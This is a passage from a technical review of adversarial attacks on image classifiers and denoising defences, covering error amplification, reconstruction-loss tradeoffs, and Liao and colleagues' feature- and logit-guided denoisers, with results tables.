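The square root also helps the attacker. An attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. Suppose, in the linear example, that a denoiser lets through only a random 1% of the dimensions of any change to the image. The original attack, computed without the denoiser, would then shift the score by 0.04 instead of 4. An attacker who knows which dimensions get through can put the full length of 4 into them and shift the score by 0.4, ten times as much as the original attack does through the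 same denoiser.

Liu and Wei tested how the direction of a perturbation affects a deep network's predictions. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, they computed an adversarial direction with PGD and drew 100 random directions. They then turned each random perturbation gradually towards the adversarial direction, rescaling it at each step to keep its length fixed. Accuracy fell abruptly, on average from 75% to 25% over about a ninth of the way from the random to the adversarial direction. This supports their model, in which the label flips once the component along the adversarial direction passes a threshold and the remaining components hardly matter. The model does not fit every image, because a small group lay so close to a decision boundary that random perturbations often changed their labels too.

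The same model helps explain why Liu and Wei's diffusion purifier did well when the attacker could not foresee its random noise. Each draw of the noise gives the purifier a different adversarial direction. Perturbations computed for two different draws had an average correlation of only 0.08. Under the same size limit, accuracy was 77.4% when they computed the attack for one draw and tested it on another, compared with 23.7% when the draws matched.

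### How the error grows inside the classifier

A deep classifier computes its logits in layers, so the effect of a residual can be measured at each one. Liao and colleagues did this for the pixel-guided U-net that had cut pixel error by 62% without improving accuracy. Let fₗ(x) be the output of layer l for the clean image, and let x_p be a changed version of that image. They define the relative perturbation at layer l as

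Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x_p) − fₗ(x)‖₁ / ‖fₗ(x)‖₁

Liao and colleagues passed three kinds of changed image through Inception v3: adversarial images, the same images after denoising, and images with Gaussian noise. The attack was four-step iterated FGSM at ε = 16/255, computed against Inception v3, Inception-ResNet v2 and a ResNet-50 together. They measured how much a layer's output changed relative to its original size, so a value of 0.1 means that it changed by a tenth. The measurements are averages over 30 randomly chosen adversarial images.

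At the pixel level, the denoised images had a much smaller perturbation than the adversarial ones. This remaining perturbation grew from layer to layer, and by the top layer it was close to that of the adversarial images. Liao and colleagues call this growth the error amplification effect. The perturbations from Gaussian noise and those left by a U-net trained on the logits were far smaller at the top layer.

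The U-net's residual thus behaves more like Denoiser A's than Denoiser B's. A second measurement supports this. When Liao and colleagues plotted the U-net's perturbation estimate against the true perturbation, the fitted line had a slope below 1. On average, the U-net removed only part of δ at each pixel and left the rest in the image, pointing in its original direction.

Shrinkage alone does not explain the top-layer result. If the U-net had scaled δ down to 38% of its size and the classifier were linear, the relative perturbation would be 38% of the adversarial level at every layer. Instead, it nearly reached the adversarial level at the top layer. Perhaps the U-net removed the harmless parts of δ more thoroughly than the harmful ones. Alternatively, the classifier's response may level off for large perturbations, so that the full perturbation has little more effect than a fraction of it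 would. Both explanations fit the curves. Liao and colleagues also do not state how strong the Gaussian noise was, so the exact gap between the noise curve and the others is hard to interpret.

The gradual growth may also depend on the network or on how it is measured. Yoon, Kim and Jang (2019), in *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs*, traced 1,000 TinyImageNet images through five convolutional networks. They used two denoisers trained on squared pixel error and took the attack gradients from a separate ResNet-18. The distance between clean and attacked features stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped at the final, fully connected layer. Denoising reduced this final distance only slightly in three of the networks. In a fourth, ResNet V2-50, denoising reduced it by 20 to 30% under the stronger FGSM attack, and this network's accuracy also benefited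 most from denoising.

Part of the jump may come from how the distances are scaled. Yoon and colleagues divide each distance by the number of values in the layer, whereas Liao and colleagues divide by the size of the clean output. The final layer has far fewer values than a convolutional layer, so Yoon and colleagues' method can make its distance look larger. By contrast, the angle between the clean and attacked features, which Yoon and colleagues also measured, grew steadily in some networks and rose and fell in others. It was close to zero at the last layer in every network except ResNet V2-50.

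*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) supports the account in which the error grows gradually. It also shows that, in the middle layers of a ResNet-50, adversarial images produced activity where the clean image produced none. The paper notes that feature noise is hard to compare between models with different architectures or training methods. The studies agree that a small pixel error can become a large output error, but they differ on where in the network this happens.

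### Where the linear approximation fails

The formula z(x + r) ≈ z(x) + Jr uses the derivatives at x, and in a deep network these change as the image changes. An exact version replaces J with its average along the straight line from x to x + r:

z(x + r) − z(x) = (∫₀¹ J(x + tr) dt) · r

Direction still matters in this version, but the sensitive directions now depend on the residual itself. The error that comes from using J(x) alone can be large. In *Neural Expansion*, the distance that an image can move in a direction u before its label changes is at least

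(margin − ρ) / ‖Ju‖₁

where the margin is the lead over the runner-up and ρ is an upper limit on the error of the linear approximation. If ρ is as large as the margin, the formula guarantees nothing.

The linear approximation is least accurate in the directions to which the network is most sensitive. *Neural Expansion* measures how far one can move before the linear prediction diverges noticeably from the network's real output. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, that distance was about three times as long in the least sensitive directions as in the most sensitive ones. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports a similar contrast for the loss of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over 512 test images at ε = 8/255. The linear approximation was much less accurate for FGSM perturbations than for random ones that also moved every pixel value by the full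 ε. Both kinds of perturbation have the same length, so only direction can explain the difference.

The accuracy of the linear formula also depends on how the classifier was trained. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measures departures from linearity in Swin Transformers, a type of vision transformer, on 10,000 ImageNet images with random changes of up to 4/255. These departures varied greatly from image to image, but were about 100 times larger in the ordinarily trained model than in two models trained for robustness. The linear formula is therefore least accurate for ordinary classifiers, which most need a denoiser.

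These results are consistent with the flat boundaries that Fawzi and colleagues found, because a boundary between two classes can be nearly flat even if the logits on either side rise and fall unevenly. Their tests also used the shortest perturbations that change the label, whereas an attack at 16/255 usually goes well past the boundary. The linear approximation should therefore be most reliable for short residuals near the clean image. It explains why a residual's direction matters, but it cannot predict the logits after a strong attack or a poor reconstruction.

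Because the Jacobian changes between images, a denoiser can also restore the prediction without recovering a perturbation that reproduces the attack. The effect of the residual r on the restored prediction depends on J(x), the derivatives at the clean image, while its effect on the reproduced attack depends on J(x'), the derivatives at the adversarial image. In a linear classifier the two matrices are identical, so r shifts the score by the same amount in both cases, with opposite signs. In a deep network, r can lie in a direction to which the classifier is insensitive at x but sensitive at x'. The denoised image then gets the right label, but the estimated perturbation fails to reproduce the attack.

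## What does a denoiser learn when it is trained only to minimise reconstruction error?

A denoiser trained on squared error learns to return the average of the clean images that could have produced its input, while one trained on absolute error learns to return their pixel-by-pixel median. Neither loss uses the classes of those images, so neither penalises an error more for being in a direction that changes the label.

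### Averages and medians of possible images

Many different clean images could lie behind one adversarial or noisy image x', some more probable than others. Let m be their average, weighted by probability. If the denoiser returns an image d, its expected squared error is

E‖d − x‖² = ‖d − m‖² + E‖x − m‖²

where E averages over the possible clean images x. The last term does not depend on d, so the best output is d = m.

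Absolute error can be minimised one pixel at a time. Making an output pixel slightly brighter increases the error for every possible image in which that pixel is darker, and reduces it equally for every image in which it is brighter. The two effects balance at the median, where half of the probability lies on each side.

Suppose a badly degraded picture shows a handwritten 7 whose horizontal stroke could be at any of three heights, all equally likely. The pixelwise average, which minimises expected squared error, contains three faint strokes, each at a third of the true brightness. The pixelwise median, which minimises expected absolute error, contains no horizontal stroke, because each of those pixels is dark in two of the three possible images. The result looks like a 1, although all three possible images are 7s.

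Squared error depends on the training targets only through their average, and a method called Noise2Noise exploits this. *Evaluating Similitude and Robustness of Deep Image Denoising Models via Adversarial Attack* (Ning, Sun and colleagues, 2023) explains that the method trains a denoiser on noisy targets instead of clean ones. The result is just as good as long as the noise averages to zero.

### Under-denoising and over-denoising

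The simplest case has a single direction in pixel space. Let s be the clean image's component along it and n the perturbation's, so that the denoiser receives u = s + n. Assume that s and n are unrelated and average to zero, with variances σ² and τ². A denoiser that multiplies u by a fixed share a has an expected squared error of

E(au − s)² = (1 − a)²σ² + a²τ²

Here (1 − a)²σ² is image signal that the denoiser has lost, and a²τ² is perturbation that it has let through. Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives the best share:

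a = σ² / (σ² + τ²)

If s and n are Gaussian, this is both the average and the median of the possible values of s, so the two losses lead to the same denoiser. For other distributions, it gives the lowest squared error of any linear denoiser.

| Image variance σ² | Perturbation variance τ² | Share kept | Error before | Error after | Lost image signal | Surviving perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
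| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.0100 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 | 0.0098 |
| 0.01 | 0.09 | 10% | 0.0900 | 0.0090 | 0.0081 | 0.0009 |

When the image has a variance of 1 and the perturbation has a variance of 0.01, the denoiser under-denoises, keeping 99% of its input and therefore nearly all of the perturbation. Removing more would increase the reconstruction error, because too much of the image signal would be lost as well. When the variances are 0.01 and 0.09, the denoiser over-denoises, keeping only 10% of its input and so removing 90% of both the perturbation and the image signal. One denoiser can do both to the same picture and still minimise its loss.

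Shrinkage would also explain why Liao and colleagues' U-net removed only part of the perturbation at each pixel, although limited training could have the same effect.

Weighting either direction more heavily in the loss would not change these shares, because each share already minimises the error in its own direction. The average m also minimises the expected squared logit error of any linear classifier. An extra loss term for the classifier can reverse the ranking of two imperfect denoisers, as it did for Denoisers A and B, but it cannot improve on a denoiser that already computes m exactly. It can help a real network whose limited capacity or training prevents it from minimising the error in every direction at once. It can also help when the classifier is nonlinear or when the goal is the right label rather than a small logit error.

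### Faint patterns that predict the class

Over-denoising does little harm if the classifier ignores the lost signal. But classifiers do use faint patterns, according to Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. In a problem with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

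E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive even after an attacker has changed every image in the worst permitted way:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful for classifying ordinary images, but a small perturbation can make it point to the wrong class.

To test whether such features exist in real data, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until a standard classifier assigned it to some other class t. They labelled each perturbed image t and trained a new classifier on these images, which all look mislabelled to a person. When they chose t at random, the new classifier still reached 63.3% accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled CIFAR-10 test images. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original images gave 95.3%.

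Gabriel Goh objected that the perturbations could also leak a little robust information about t. Ilyas and colleagues report that he found such leakage can account for a small part of the accuracy in the random version. A second version of the experiment answers this objection better. In that version, a fixed rule set t from the true class, so every dog might be labelled "cat", for example. The visible content was then consistently paired with the wrong class, and a classifier that relied on it would have failed the test, but accuracy was still 43.7%.

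Preetum Nakkiran raised a more serious objection by building adversarial images that don't exploit non-robust features at all, and from which no classifier could learn anything general. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and claim only that non-robust features are one cause of adversarial vulnerability. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, the overlap that arises when a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) takes up the philosophical question of what the faint patterns are. It accepts that they predict labels on new images, but argues that the field needs a theory of artefacts to make sense of them.

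The argument about denoising requires only that some faint patterns predict the class. The 43.7% figure is strong evidence that some do, but it does not show that any particular δ consists of such patterns.

Ilyas and colleagues' theoretical model also shows why a classifier might rely on low-variance directions. With two Gaussian classes centred on μ and −μ and independent directions, the most accurate classifier weights each direction by the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class. A low-variance direction can therefore receive a very large weight. Reconstruction training, by contrast, preserves a direction better the more the images vary along it.

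The two directions in the table above can form a small classification problem, with invented numbers. In the strong direction, the classes are centred on ±0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, for a total variance of 1. In the faint direction, they are centred on ±0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.06, for a total variance of 0.01. A classifier that uses only the faint direction is right 91% of the time, compared with 77% for one that uses only the strong direction. The best classifier using both gives the faint direction about 24 times as much weight as the strong one. An attacker then pushes each image by 0.3 in the faint direction, towards the wrong class, and the attacked image goes through the denoiser that keeps 99% of the strong direction and 10% of the faint one.

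| Images | Squared pixel error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0 | 94% |
| Clean, denoised | 0.008 | 83% |
| Attacked | 0.090 | 0.2% |
| Attacked, denoised | 0.013 | 54% |

The denoiser cuts the squared error of the attacked images by 85%, but accuracy on them recovers only to about 50%. It also lowers accuracy on clean images by 11 percentage points. The remaining perturbation roughly cancels the evidence in the strong direction, and the denoiser has removed most of the genuine evidence in the faint direction.

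This problem would be smaller for a classifier that did not rely on faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt the training images to contain mainly the features used by an adversarially trained classifier. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with considerable resistance to attack.

### Perturbations that depend on the image and the classifier

The shrinkage formula assumes that the perturbation is unrelated to the image. A real attack violates this assumption, because δ depends on the image and its label. The best output on squared error is still the average of the possible clean images, but the average can look very different. If c is the covariance between s and n, the best share becomes

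a = (σ² + c) / (σ² + 2c + τ²)

Suppose that clean images score +1 or −1 along the classifier's sensitive direction, depending on their class, and that the attack always moves the score by 1.5 towards the other class. An image with a true score of +1 then reaches the denoiser with a score of −0.5. A denoiser that treats the attack as independent noise multiplies this score by 0.31 and returns −0.15, which still has the wrong sign. If the denoiser also accounts for the covariance of −1.5 between the clean score and the attack, the best multiplier is −2, and it recovers the true score of +1.

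This success depends on knowing the attack. Given a clean image with a score of +1, the same denoiser returns −2, introducing an error. A nonlinear network could learn to treat scores near 0.5 differently from scores near 1, but an attack that moves the score by 2 would defeat that too, because it would give an image of one class the same score as clean images of the other. If the two were equally common, the average clean score for that input would be zero. A real denoiser can also use the rest of the picture, where a perturbed cat still looks like a cat. Training on adversarial images therefore helps a denoiser, but part of what it learns is specific to the attacks and classifiers used in training.

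A denoiser trained on Gaussian noise cannot learn any of this. Gaussian noise has the same variance in every direction, so the denoiser lets through most of the noise or attack that lies in directions along which images vary a lot. It also minimises the average error over random noise, and its error can be low on average but high in the worst case. Ning and colleagues tested the worst case by adding a small perturbation to images that already contained Gaussian noise. They used PGD to push the denoiser's output as far as possible from the clean image while keeping the combined noise close to Gaussian. The output of DnCNN, Zhang and colleagues' network, got worse by more than 4 decibels, so its squared error grew by a factor of at least 2.5.

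The same perturbed images also fooled many other neural denoisers, including some that Ning and colleagues had expected to behave differently. BM3D, a classical method without a neural network, was somewhat resistant. These attacks targeted picture quality, not a classifier's label, so they show only that good average performance on Gaussian noise does not protect a denoiser against a chosen perturbation.

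In *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) placed an autoencoder trained on squared error in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier and measured the effect on labels. When PGD at 5/255 took the autoencoder into account, accuracy was 5.14%, compared with 2.58% for an attack on the classifier alone. The autoencoder helped far more against attacks computed on a different network, raising accuracy under transferred PGD at 10/255 from 28.56% to 49.45%.

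An autoencoder trained only for reconstruction keeps some class information, since the classifier still labelled 88.32% of the reconstructed clean images correctly. Kim and colleagues' suggestion that it is less sensitive to attacks because it learns features without any class-related information therefore can't be literally true. It is more plausible that reconstruction training doesn't favour class information over other detail. That would fit their further experiment on handwritten digits, in which they trained one encoder for both classification and reconstruction. Increasing the weight on reconstruction raised accuracy under PGD at 20/255 from 28.78% to 39.86%, but at 50/255 accuracy stayed below 1%.

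### The classification-distortion theorem

Reconstruction error and classification error can also conflict when the noise is random and the denoiser is the best possible one. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019), in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, consider a clean image X, a degraded version Y and a restored version X̂. They fix a classifier c₀ for two classes and ask how low its error rate on X̂ can go:

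C(D, P) = the lowest error rate of c₀ on X̂, subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D and d(p_X, p_X̂) ≤ P

Δ is any measure of the difference between the original and restored images, such as squared error, and D is the highest average Δ allowed. The function d measures how far the distribution of restored images is from that of clean ones, as an indication of how natural they look, and P is the highest d allowed. The theorem is that if d is convex in its second argument, as many standard measures are, then C never rises when D or P rises, and C is convex in both.

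Relaxing a limit allows more restoration methods, so the lowest achievable error rate cannot rise. Convexity follows from choosing at random between two restoration methods for each image. The mixture's error rate and distortion are the averages of the two methods' values, and its distance from the clean distribution is at most the average of theirs.

The theorem proves less than its usual summary, which is that distortion, perceptual difference and classification error cannot all be minimal together. The function it describes never rises, but it can stay flat. If a denoiser could recover every clean image exactly and the classifier made no mistakes on clean images, all three quantities would be zero and the theorem would still hold. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception-Classification Tradeoff* (2023) makes a related distinction, calling the 2019 result a simple tradeoff and its own a strict one.

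Where a conflict does exist, it can be small. In an example by Liu and colleagues, 70% of the clean signals come from a Gaussian centred on −1 and 30% from one centred on +1, both with variance 1. They add Gaussian noise of variance 1 and multiply the result by a. The classifier is the best one for clean signals. Working through their settings gives these values:

| Multiplier a | Squared error | Classification error |
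|---|---|---|
| 1 (no denoising) | 1.00 | 21.2% |
| 2/3 | 0.67 | 20.6% |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 20.4% |

Squared error is lowest at a = 2/3 and classification error at a = 1/2, so no single multiplier minimises both. The denoiser with the lowest squared error has a classification error only about 0.2 percentage points above the minimum, but the gap can be much larger in other problems. In compression tests on handwritten digits and house numbers, *Task-Oriented Lossy Compression with Data, Perception, and Classification Constraints* (2024) found that accepting slightly more distortion could greatly improve classification accuracy.

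Liu and colleagues also trained networks to remove heavy Gaussian noise from handwritten digits and to sharpen low-resolution images. Their loss combined squared error, a measure of naturalness and the classifier's own loss. Better classification always came with more distortion, less natural images or both. One reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), which published the paper, complained that the experiments covered only handwritten digits with Gaussian noise. The published version adds low-resolution photographs from CIFAR-10, but no adversarial images.

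The theorem applies to adversarial images if the attack is defence-unaware, the classifier is fixed and each image has one true class. The attack is then just another way of degrading X into Y, and a stricter limit on pixel error can never lower the best achievable classification error. The proof fails for a defence-aware attack because Y changes with the restoration method, whereas the step that mixes two methods assumes that both receive the same degraded images. The theorem also doesn't explain why a particular network fails, because it describes only the optimal restoration under each limit, and a network such as Liao and colleagues' U-net may be far from optimal.

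Liu and colleagues also prove in their preprint that the best classifier for restored images cannot outperform the best classifier for the degraded images, because restoration can remove information about the class but cannot add any. If the type of degradation is known, they recommend training a classifier directly on degraded images. If it is unknown, they recommend keeping the classifier fixed and including its error in the restoration method's objective.

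### A better picture with a worse label

In the theorem's setting, better pictures may come with somewhat lower accuracy. An attacker can make this conflict much sharper. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *MIGA* by attacking denoisers through their input. They added heavy Gaussian noise to photographs from ten ImageNet classes, then added a small adversarial perturbation. They chose the perturbation so that it would be hard to see, the denoised picture would stay close to the clean one, and a ResNet-50 classifier would mislabel the denoised picture.

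The table compares four denoisers with and without the attack. It reports picture quality as the peak signal-to-noise ratio in decibels, where a higher value means a lower squared error.

| Denoiser | Quality, no attack | Accuracy, no attack | Quality, attacked | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xformer | 23.63 | 84.73% | 25.64 | 35.23% |
| Restormer | 22.36 | 89.85% | 30.77 | 51.54% |
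| PromptIR | 22.83 | 85.77% | 24.20 | 21.31% |
| AFM | 23.01 | 86.43% | 31.28 | 42.99% |

MIGA brought the denoised image closer to the clean one but made the classifier much less accurate with all four denoisers, including AFM, which is designed to resist attacks. Restormer's gain of 8.41 decibels corresponds to about one-seventh of the squared error, yet accuracy fell by 38 points. A conventional attack on Restormer, aimed only at image quality, reduced quality to 15.98 decibels but left accuracy at 64.77%, higher than under MIGA.

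Image quality improved because Li and colleagues used the clean images in the attack, so part of the perturbation helped the denoiser remove the Gaussian noise. They also attacked the denoiser and the classifier together, which makes this a defence-aware test. The results therefore do not measure how well the four denoisers would reverse an ordinary attack on the classifier. They do show that, with the same denoiser and classifier, squared error can fall sharply while the predictions get much worse.

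Li and colleagues describe the denoised images as having altered semantics, but they use the term for two different effects. In the classification test, the picture of a leopard still looks like a leopard, but the classifier labels it a Maltese dog. In another test, they steered the denoiser towards versions of street photographs with different words on the signs. The overlap score between the altered text and the words read by text-recognition software rose from 0.57 to 0.83, so the content of the pictures themselves had changed.

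## What changes when the denoiser is trained on the classifier's features or outputs?

Liao and colleagues trained their denoiser to minimize error measured inside the classifier instead of in pixels, and accuracy under the 16/255 attack on Inception v3 rose from 13.8% to about 70%. They changed only the training loss, keeping the same U-net and 210,000 adversarial images. The gain disappears when the attacker takes the denoiser into account.

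### Three training losses

Each training step starts with a clean image x and an adversarial version x' generated in advance. The denoiser turns x' into D(x'). A guide classifier with fixed weights, here Inception v3, then processes both D(x') and x. The loss measures the difference between the classifier's features or outputs for the two images, and its gradient passes back through the classifier to update the denoiser.

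Write h(x) for the feature maps of the classifier's last convolutional layer and z(x), as before, for its logits. Liao and colleagues tried three losses:

feature loss: ‖h(D(x')) − h(x)‖₁

logit loss: ‖z(D(x')) − z(x)‖₁

label loss: L(D(x'), y), the classifier's own loss on the denoised image

Only the label loss needs the true label y. The feature and logit losses take their targets from the classifier's response to the clean image, so they can be used with unlabelled photographs. They therefore train the denoiser for benign alignment, even where Inception v3 mislabels the clean image, while the label loss trains it for accuracy.

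The gradient of the logit loss with respect to the denoised pixels is

Jᵀ · sign(z(D(x')) − z(x))

with J taken at the denoised image. Attacks use a gradient of the same form, Jᵀg, so this training corrects the denoiser most strongly in the directions that attacks exploit. An error that affects no logit receives no correction at all.

The feature loss is stricter than the logit loss. Inception v3 averages each feature map over all positions before it computes the logits, so a feature that moves within the picture raises the feature loss without changing the prediction. Liao and colleagues tried both losses because feature maps carry more information, while logits represent the classification more directly.

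The table shows Inception v3's accuracy under attacks computed without taking the denoiser into account. The last row is for ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier on attacks computed against several models and uses no denoiser.

| Training | Clean images | Attack on Inception v3, 4/255 | Attack on Inception v3, 16/255 | Transferred attack, 4/255 | Transferred attack, 16/255 |
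|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 76.7% | 14.5% | 14.4% | 61.2% | 41.0% |
| Denoiser, pixel loss | 75.3% | 20.0% | 13.8% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Denoiser, feature loss | 76.1% | 73.7% | 67.4% | 74.3% | 71.8% |
| Denoiser, logit loss | 76.2% | 75.2% | 69.2% | 75.1% | 72.2% |
| Denoiser, label loss | 74.9% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 71.1% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9% | 69.8% | 58.0% | 72.4% | 62.0% |

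All three guided denoisers beat adversarial training under every attack, but they lowered accuracy on clean images by 0.5 to 1.8 points. They also needed far less training, using 30,000 clean images and fewer than 30 passes through the data, while adversarial training used 1.2 million images and about 200 passes.

At 16/255, the denoiser trained with the label loss scores 5.8 points higher on 20,000 attacked images than the one trained with the feature loss. Liao and colleagues call the differences between the three guided denoisers insignificant, but this gap is too large to attribute to the choice of test images. Training each denoiser several times would show whether the gap persists across runs.

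The label-guided denoiser also does slightly better on images attacked at 4/255 than on clean ones. Its training inputs included no clean images, which may fully explain this. Another possibility is label leaking, which Liao and colleagues describe as a known problem with FGSM. A perturbation computed from the true label contains information about that label, and a denoiser trained on labels would benefit from using it. They prefer to compute attacks from the predicted label, but for clean images this is usually the true label. The denoiser's advantage disappears on attacks transferred from Inception v4, as one would expect if it had learned something specific to the attacks in its training set.

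### Other classifiers and unseen classes

A denoiser guided by one classifier can protect another. Liao and colleagues put the denoiser guided by Inception v3's logits in front of a ResNet and tested it on the attacks from the Inception v3 test set. At 16/255, the ResNet's accuracy rose from 38.4% to 71.7%, close to the 72.9% it reached with a denoiser guided by its own logits. Its clean accuracy was 77.4% with the Inception-guided denoiser and 78.4% with the ResNet-guided one. This was a relatively easy test, since at 4/255 the ResNet's accuracy was 63.3% without a denoiser, compared with 14.5% for Inception v3.

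The denoiser also worked on classes missing from its training images. Liao and colleagues trained a logit-guided version on 750 ImageNet classes and tested it on the other 250. It raised accuracy on adversarial images at 16/255 from 15.3% to 65.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only 0.3 points. The denoiser therefore cannot depend on memorising what each class looks like, although its guide classifier had been trained on all 1,000 classes.

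A defence using feature-guided denoisers won the defence track of a 2017 competition organised by Google Brain, ahead of 106 other teams. It used four classifiers, each with its own denoiser, and averaged their logits. The organisers ran each defence against 91 untargeted and 65 targeted attacks from the competing teams. The win is good evidence of resistance to a wide range of attacks, but general-purpose attacks are a much weaker test than an attack aimed at this particular denoiser.

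### A helpful perturbation?

The logit-guided denoiser restores the prediction but moves the image further from the original. Averaged over 30 adversarial images, its output had a larger pixel error than its input.

Liao and colleagues also plotted this denoiser's perturbation estimate against the true perturbation δ. The points were widely scattered around a fitted line with a slope above 1, whereas the pixel-guided denoiser's slope was below 1.

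Let k be the slope and e the scatter, so that the perturbation estimate is kδ + e. The residual is then

r = (1 − k)δ − e

If k is the least-squares slope, e is perpendicular to δ when all the fitted pixels are taken together, so

‖r‖² = (1 − k)²‖δ‖² + ‖e‖²

Suppose, for illustration, that k is 1.2. The overshoot then contributes only 0.04‖δ‖² to the residual's squared length, so for the residual to be longer than δ, the scatter e must be at least 98% as long as δ. Most of the added pixel error therefore comes from changes unrelated to the attack's direction.

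Liao and colleagues conclude that the denoiser removes much of the adversarial perturbation, as the strong correlation between the estimate and δ indicates, and also adds a perturbation of its own that makes the image easier to classify. They call the denoiser an "anti-adversarial transformer".

The evidence for the second part is weaker. Much of e may be harmless, like the error of Denoiser B, because the logit loss does not penalise changes that leave the logits the same. The logit loss also penalises a score above its clean value as much as one below it, so minimising it would not make an image easier to classify than the original. Any helpful perturbation should therefore do no more than cancel what remains of the attack. The label loss, by contrast, keeps falling as the true class's lead grows. A direct test would be to add e alone to clean images and measure the change in the margin,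 but Liao and colleagues do not report one.

Moving past the clean image, in the direction opposite to the attack, does not reliably help either. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*, Chen and Lu (2025) subtracted PGD perturbations from clean CIFAR-10 images. A ResNet-18 labelled 89.94% of the results correctly, compared with 95.16% for what appear to be the unmodified images. In a linear classifier, the same subtraction would have increased every correct margin.

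Some defences add a helpful perturbation instead of trying to remove the attack. Chen and Lu describe an "anti-adversary" layer that pushes an image away from the decision boundary, towards the class the classifier already predicts. They point out that this helps only if the prediction is right. If the attack has already succeeded, the layer strengthens the wrong answer. Liao and colleagues' denoiser avoids this problem because it learned from pairs of attacked and clean images.

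This counts as reversing the attack if the goal is to recover the original prediction. But as a pixel-by-pixel estimate of the perturbation δ, it is worse than assuming no attack, because its error is ‖r‖, which is larger than the error of ‖δ‖ from estimating zero. The estimate might still reproduce the wrong label when added to the clean image. Pixel error doesn't determine whether it would, and Liao and colleagues did not test this.

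### Attacks that include the denoiser

With perturbations of up to 4/255, the guided denoisers had kept accuracy between 73.7% and 75.8% against attacks that did not take the denoiser into account. Athalye and Carlini reduced the released version's accuracy to 0% with a PGD attack that did, and the targeted form of their attack succeeded every time. They note that Uesato and colleagues had also found the defence ineffective.

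They also reject the threat model behind the original results, which assumes the attacker is unaware of the defence. Carlini had helped define this attacker, but only as an extremely weak opponent that could expose very poor defences. They argue that even in a black-box setting, an attacker may know that a defence exists and lack only its exact parameters.

The training loss could not have prevented this failure, because it covers only a fixed list of attacks. If ℓ is any of the losses above, training minimises

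the average of ℓ(D(xᵢ + δᵢ), xᵢ) over the stored pairs

A guarantee for an image x would require a small value of

the maximum of ℓ(D(x + δ), x) over every δ within the limit ε

Liao and colleagues train on seven perturbations of each clean image, and a low loss on those seven does not limit the loss on others. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the combined system is J·J_D, where J is the classifier's Jacobian and J_D is the denoiser's. The combined system can therefore be most sensitive in different directions from the classifier alone.

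A denoiser can be perfect in training and still fail, as an example with invented numbers shows. A linear classifier uses the sign of the score w·x, and clean images score +1 or −1. Every clean image also has a component along another direction u, perpendicular to w, that is exactly twice its score. All the training attacks move images along w. The denoiser learns to replace the component along w with half the component along u. This restores every training image exactly, so the pixel loss and the logit loss are both zero.

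The combined system now depends only on u, so the denoiser has removed the classifier's original weakness but made the system vulnerable to changes along u. If an image has a score of 1 and a component of 2 along u, an attacker can move it by 2.5 in the opposite direction, leaving a component of −0.5. The denoiser then reconstructs a score of −0.25, which gives the wrong label. Without the denoiser, this attack would not have changed the classifier's score.

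Liao and colleagues recognised that their results depended on the attacks used in training. They proposed training on more kinds of attack, or having another network generate attacks during training. New attacks help only to the extent that they expose the current denoiser's weaknesses, so they need to be computed through that denoiser.

### Later feature-space denoisers

In *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2020) built NRP, the purifier that also appeared in Niu and colleagues' comparison of defences. They wanted a denoiser that was independent of any particular classifier or set of labels, and trained it using features from a fixed VGG network. The training attacks start with random noise and then push the image's VGG features as far as possible from those of the clean image, within the limit ε. The purifier learns to bring the features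 back. Its loss weights feature error by 1, squared pixel error by 0.01 and a term from a critic network by 0.005. The critic learns to tell purified images from clean ones.

The purifier also omits the direct connection from input to output in Liao and colleagues' U-net, because that connection could let the perturbation back in. The ablation tests, which remove parts of the method one at a time, again support feature guidance. Removing the pixel loss reduced performance slightly, but without the feature loss the purifier did not converge to anything useful.

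Naseer and colleagues compared several defences placed in front of an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet v2. They computed the attacks on four other networks together, with ε up to 16/255, without accounting for the defences. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded, so lower is better. Attacks transfer better between networks when they use momentum, random changes to the input or translation invariance, which means optimising the attack over shifted copies of the image.

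| Attack | JPEG | Liao and colleagues' denoiser | NRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.1% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Translation-invariant FGSM | 43.3% | 29.9% | 7.9% |
| Iterated FGSM with momentum | 67.7% | 38.6% | 10.1% |
| The same, translation-invariant | 77.2% | 73.3% | 27.8% |
| Iterated attack with random input changes | 82.5% | 57.7% | 11.4% |
| The same, translation-invariant | 83.4% | 82.6% | 31.9% |

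Liao and colleagues' denoiser does very well against FGSM, which was in its training set, but is no better than JPEG against the strongest attack. A fixed training set can leave a denoiser vulnerable to new attacks even when the attacker does not know about the denoiser.

NRP generalises much better across transferred attacks, and it also protected an object detector without retraining. It is weaker against attacks computed directly on the protected classifier, and it did worse than JPEG in Niu and colleagues' test with PGD at 8/255. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists both denoisers among established defences.

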